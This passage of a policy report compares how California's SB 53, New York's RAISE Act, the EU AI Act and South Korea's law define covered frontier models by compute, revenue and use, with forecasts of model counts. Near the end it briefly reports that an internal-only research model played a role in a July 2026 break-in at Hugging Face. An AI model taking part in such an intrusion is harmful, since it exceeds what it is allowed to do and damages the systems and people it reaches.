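The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. However, the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a law firm that fine-tunes an existing frontier model with a little extra compute shouldn't become one. The EU's one-third rule has a similar result.

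All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. They must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

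The revenue test spares smaller companies the heavier duties, but revenue can be a poor measure of an AI company's resources. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it had any sales. It would have only the lighter duties until its revenue grew, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would probably cover it in full.

California's legislature deliberately left models trained with less compute out of SB 53. It wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. The Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple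 and whether outsiders can check it. Those are the main advantages of using training compute as the test, so the department may find it hard to recommend anything else.

### New York's abandoned rule on distillation

The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act was meant to cover small models that learn from large ones. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by distilling such a model. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the distilled model also had to have a compute cost above $5 million.

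That limit would have excluded many useful student models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The three-billion-parameter student in the earlier distillation example would cost about $38,000 to train. Even counting the computation its teacher used to score the training text, the cost would have been under $2 million. Without the limit, though, the clause could have covered a tiny model distilled only to sort emails, because it depended on where a model came from and not on how broad its abilities were.

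New York dropped the clause before the law took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and that the law applies from 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions as California's law and does not mention distillation. The amendment also replaced a compute-spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

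New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, and it makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. This protects universities more directly than the EU Commission's choice to leave academic models out of the evidence for its compute threshold.

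### South Korea's separate tests for compute and use

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has one set of duties for systems trained with very large amounts of compute and another for "high-impact" uses, such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions. A presidential decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so the government can change it without asking the legislature to amend the Act. California's Department of Technology can't change that state's threshold without the legislature.

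Keeping the two tests separate lets the law attach duties to a small system for screening loan applicants because of how it is used. Neither test would cover a small chatbot that people use for recipes and homework. The compute test also doesn't depend on breadth as California's does, because California's applies only to foundation models.

### Federal attempts to override the states

By October 2026 Illinois had joined California and New York with a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government may override all three laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York's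 governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

Congress could override the states more directly. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators also want to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If either draft becomes law, the definitions in California and New York could lose much of their force within a year or two of taking effect.

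### Why a threshold might need to move up or down

Lawmakers who set a numerical threshold also have to decide when to change it. Erben and colleagues describe three reasons to change a compute threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because a model can reach the same abilities with less compute. Limited staff is a reason to raise it, because regulators can examine only so many models. Society may also adapt to an ability that was once dangerous. For instance, a model that finds software flaws may pose less risk once defenders also use AI to find and fix them.

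How to balance these pressures depends on the threshold's purpose. If a regulator wants to study each new generation of models as it appears, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If it wants to cover every model with a certain ability, the threshold should fall. Erben and colleagues prefer the first aim, so they recommend raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They would rather use other means to address older abilities in models trained with less compute, because lowering the threshold could bring in many outdated models.

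One proposal is to review the threshold twice a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold needs to roughly double every six months to keep pace. A limit of 10^25 set in late 2023 and raised 4.5-fold a year would reach about 9 × 10^26 by late 2026. By then, even the proposed limit of 10^26 would cover many models well behind the leading ones.

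Frequent changes to the threshold make planning harder, since a training run often takes two to six months and the threshold could change before it ends. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish an expected range for future thresholds.

A threshold set in dollars allows more compute as computation gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the $100 million in New York's original law would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If computation cost half as much, it would pay for 2.9 × 10^26, so fewer models of a given size would be covered. This automatic rise might suit a rule for the most advanced models, but it makes a rule for general-purpose models worse, because the compute needed for a broadly competent model is falling.

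### How many models a fixed threshold would catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would pass different thresholds by 2028. Kumar and Manning first projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated how much of it companies would use to train models for release, and divided that amount among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median results, with the middle 90% in brackets.

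| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are cumulative, while the third counts only each year's new models. On the median figures, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028, compared with 15 within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute.

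These numbers matter most for a regulator's staffing. If four people needed a month to examine one model, the 77 models expected above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 would take about 26 person-years, and the 24 models above 10^26 FLOP would take eight.

The forecast looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's separate projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP is within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and their ranges included every observed count. But they had used data from the same years to build the method, which makes this check weaker evidence.

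The number of models that the EU would regulate could be higher or lower than their figures. The database they used includes only notable models, so it probably misses some, especially smaller ones, but some of the models it does include may never go on sale in Europe. Erben and colleagues' forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is much less certain. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates up to August 2026.

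### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, but a developer's duties would then depend on how much compute its rivals use. Suppose the largest model so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the law covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP prepares to comply. While that run is under way, a rival announces a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, so the law no longer covers the model the company prepared for.

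Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for a period such as three months, which would help with short training runs. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose. A laboratory could keep smaller rivals under regulation by not disclosing its largest training run. A relative threshold also doesn't account for better training methods, so a small model could match last year's leading model and still fall below the threshold.

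A relative threshold would make little sense for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because a chatbot that can write letters, explain tax forms and debug programs doesn't become narrower when another company trains a larger model.

### Three models under each rule

Three hypothetical models show where these rules give different results. The first is a small chatbot, distilled from a larger one and trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It does a wide range of tasks competently and has 20 million users, but its developer spends only $30 million a year. The second was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and only predicts the shapes of proteins. The third is a leading laboratory's most capable general model, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory uses it for research and hasn't released it. The laboratory has annual revenue of several billion dollars and spends more than that on developing general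 models.

| Rule | Small, popular chatbot | Huge protein model | Unreleased general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of a general-purpose model | Yes | No | Yes, but duties may not apply |
| EU indicative criterion (10^23 FLOP) | No | No, wrong form of output | Yes |
| EU systemic-risk presumption (10^25 FLOP) | No | No, not general-purpose | Yes, if the Act applies |
| Designation by the Commission | Possible | No, not general-purpose | Possible, if the Act applies |
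| Direct test of generality | Probably | No | Yes, if examiners get access |
| Reach among general-purpose models | Yes | No | No |
| $1 billion spending test | No | No, unless the developer also builds general models | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, not a foundation model | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No, not a foundation model | Yes |
| South Korea's compute test | No | Possibly | Unclear before release |
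| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | No | Yes, unless limited to general models | Yes |

The small chatbot is general-purpose under the EU's definition, but none of the compute thresholds in the table covers it, and neither does the spending test. A regulator would have to identify it by its users or test it directly.

Most of the rules don't cover the protein model because they require breadth as well as compute. That is correct for a law about general-purpose models, but the model could still be dangerous. President Biden's now-revoked executive order set a separate, lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A government worried about biological weapons could do the same without calling the model general-purpose.

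Unreleased models are the easiest case for California's and New York's laws, which cover developers from the start of training and require large developers to manage the risks of internal use. A test based on reach would miss these models, since hardly anyone outside the laboratory uses them.

EU law is less clear about models kept in-house, because most duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume these models fall outside the AI Act. It cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role in a July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

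Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model only to suggest experiments could reasonably claim this exemption. Its claim would be much weaker if it also used the model to check every answer from its public chatbot for safety.
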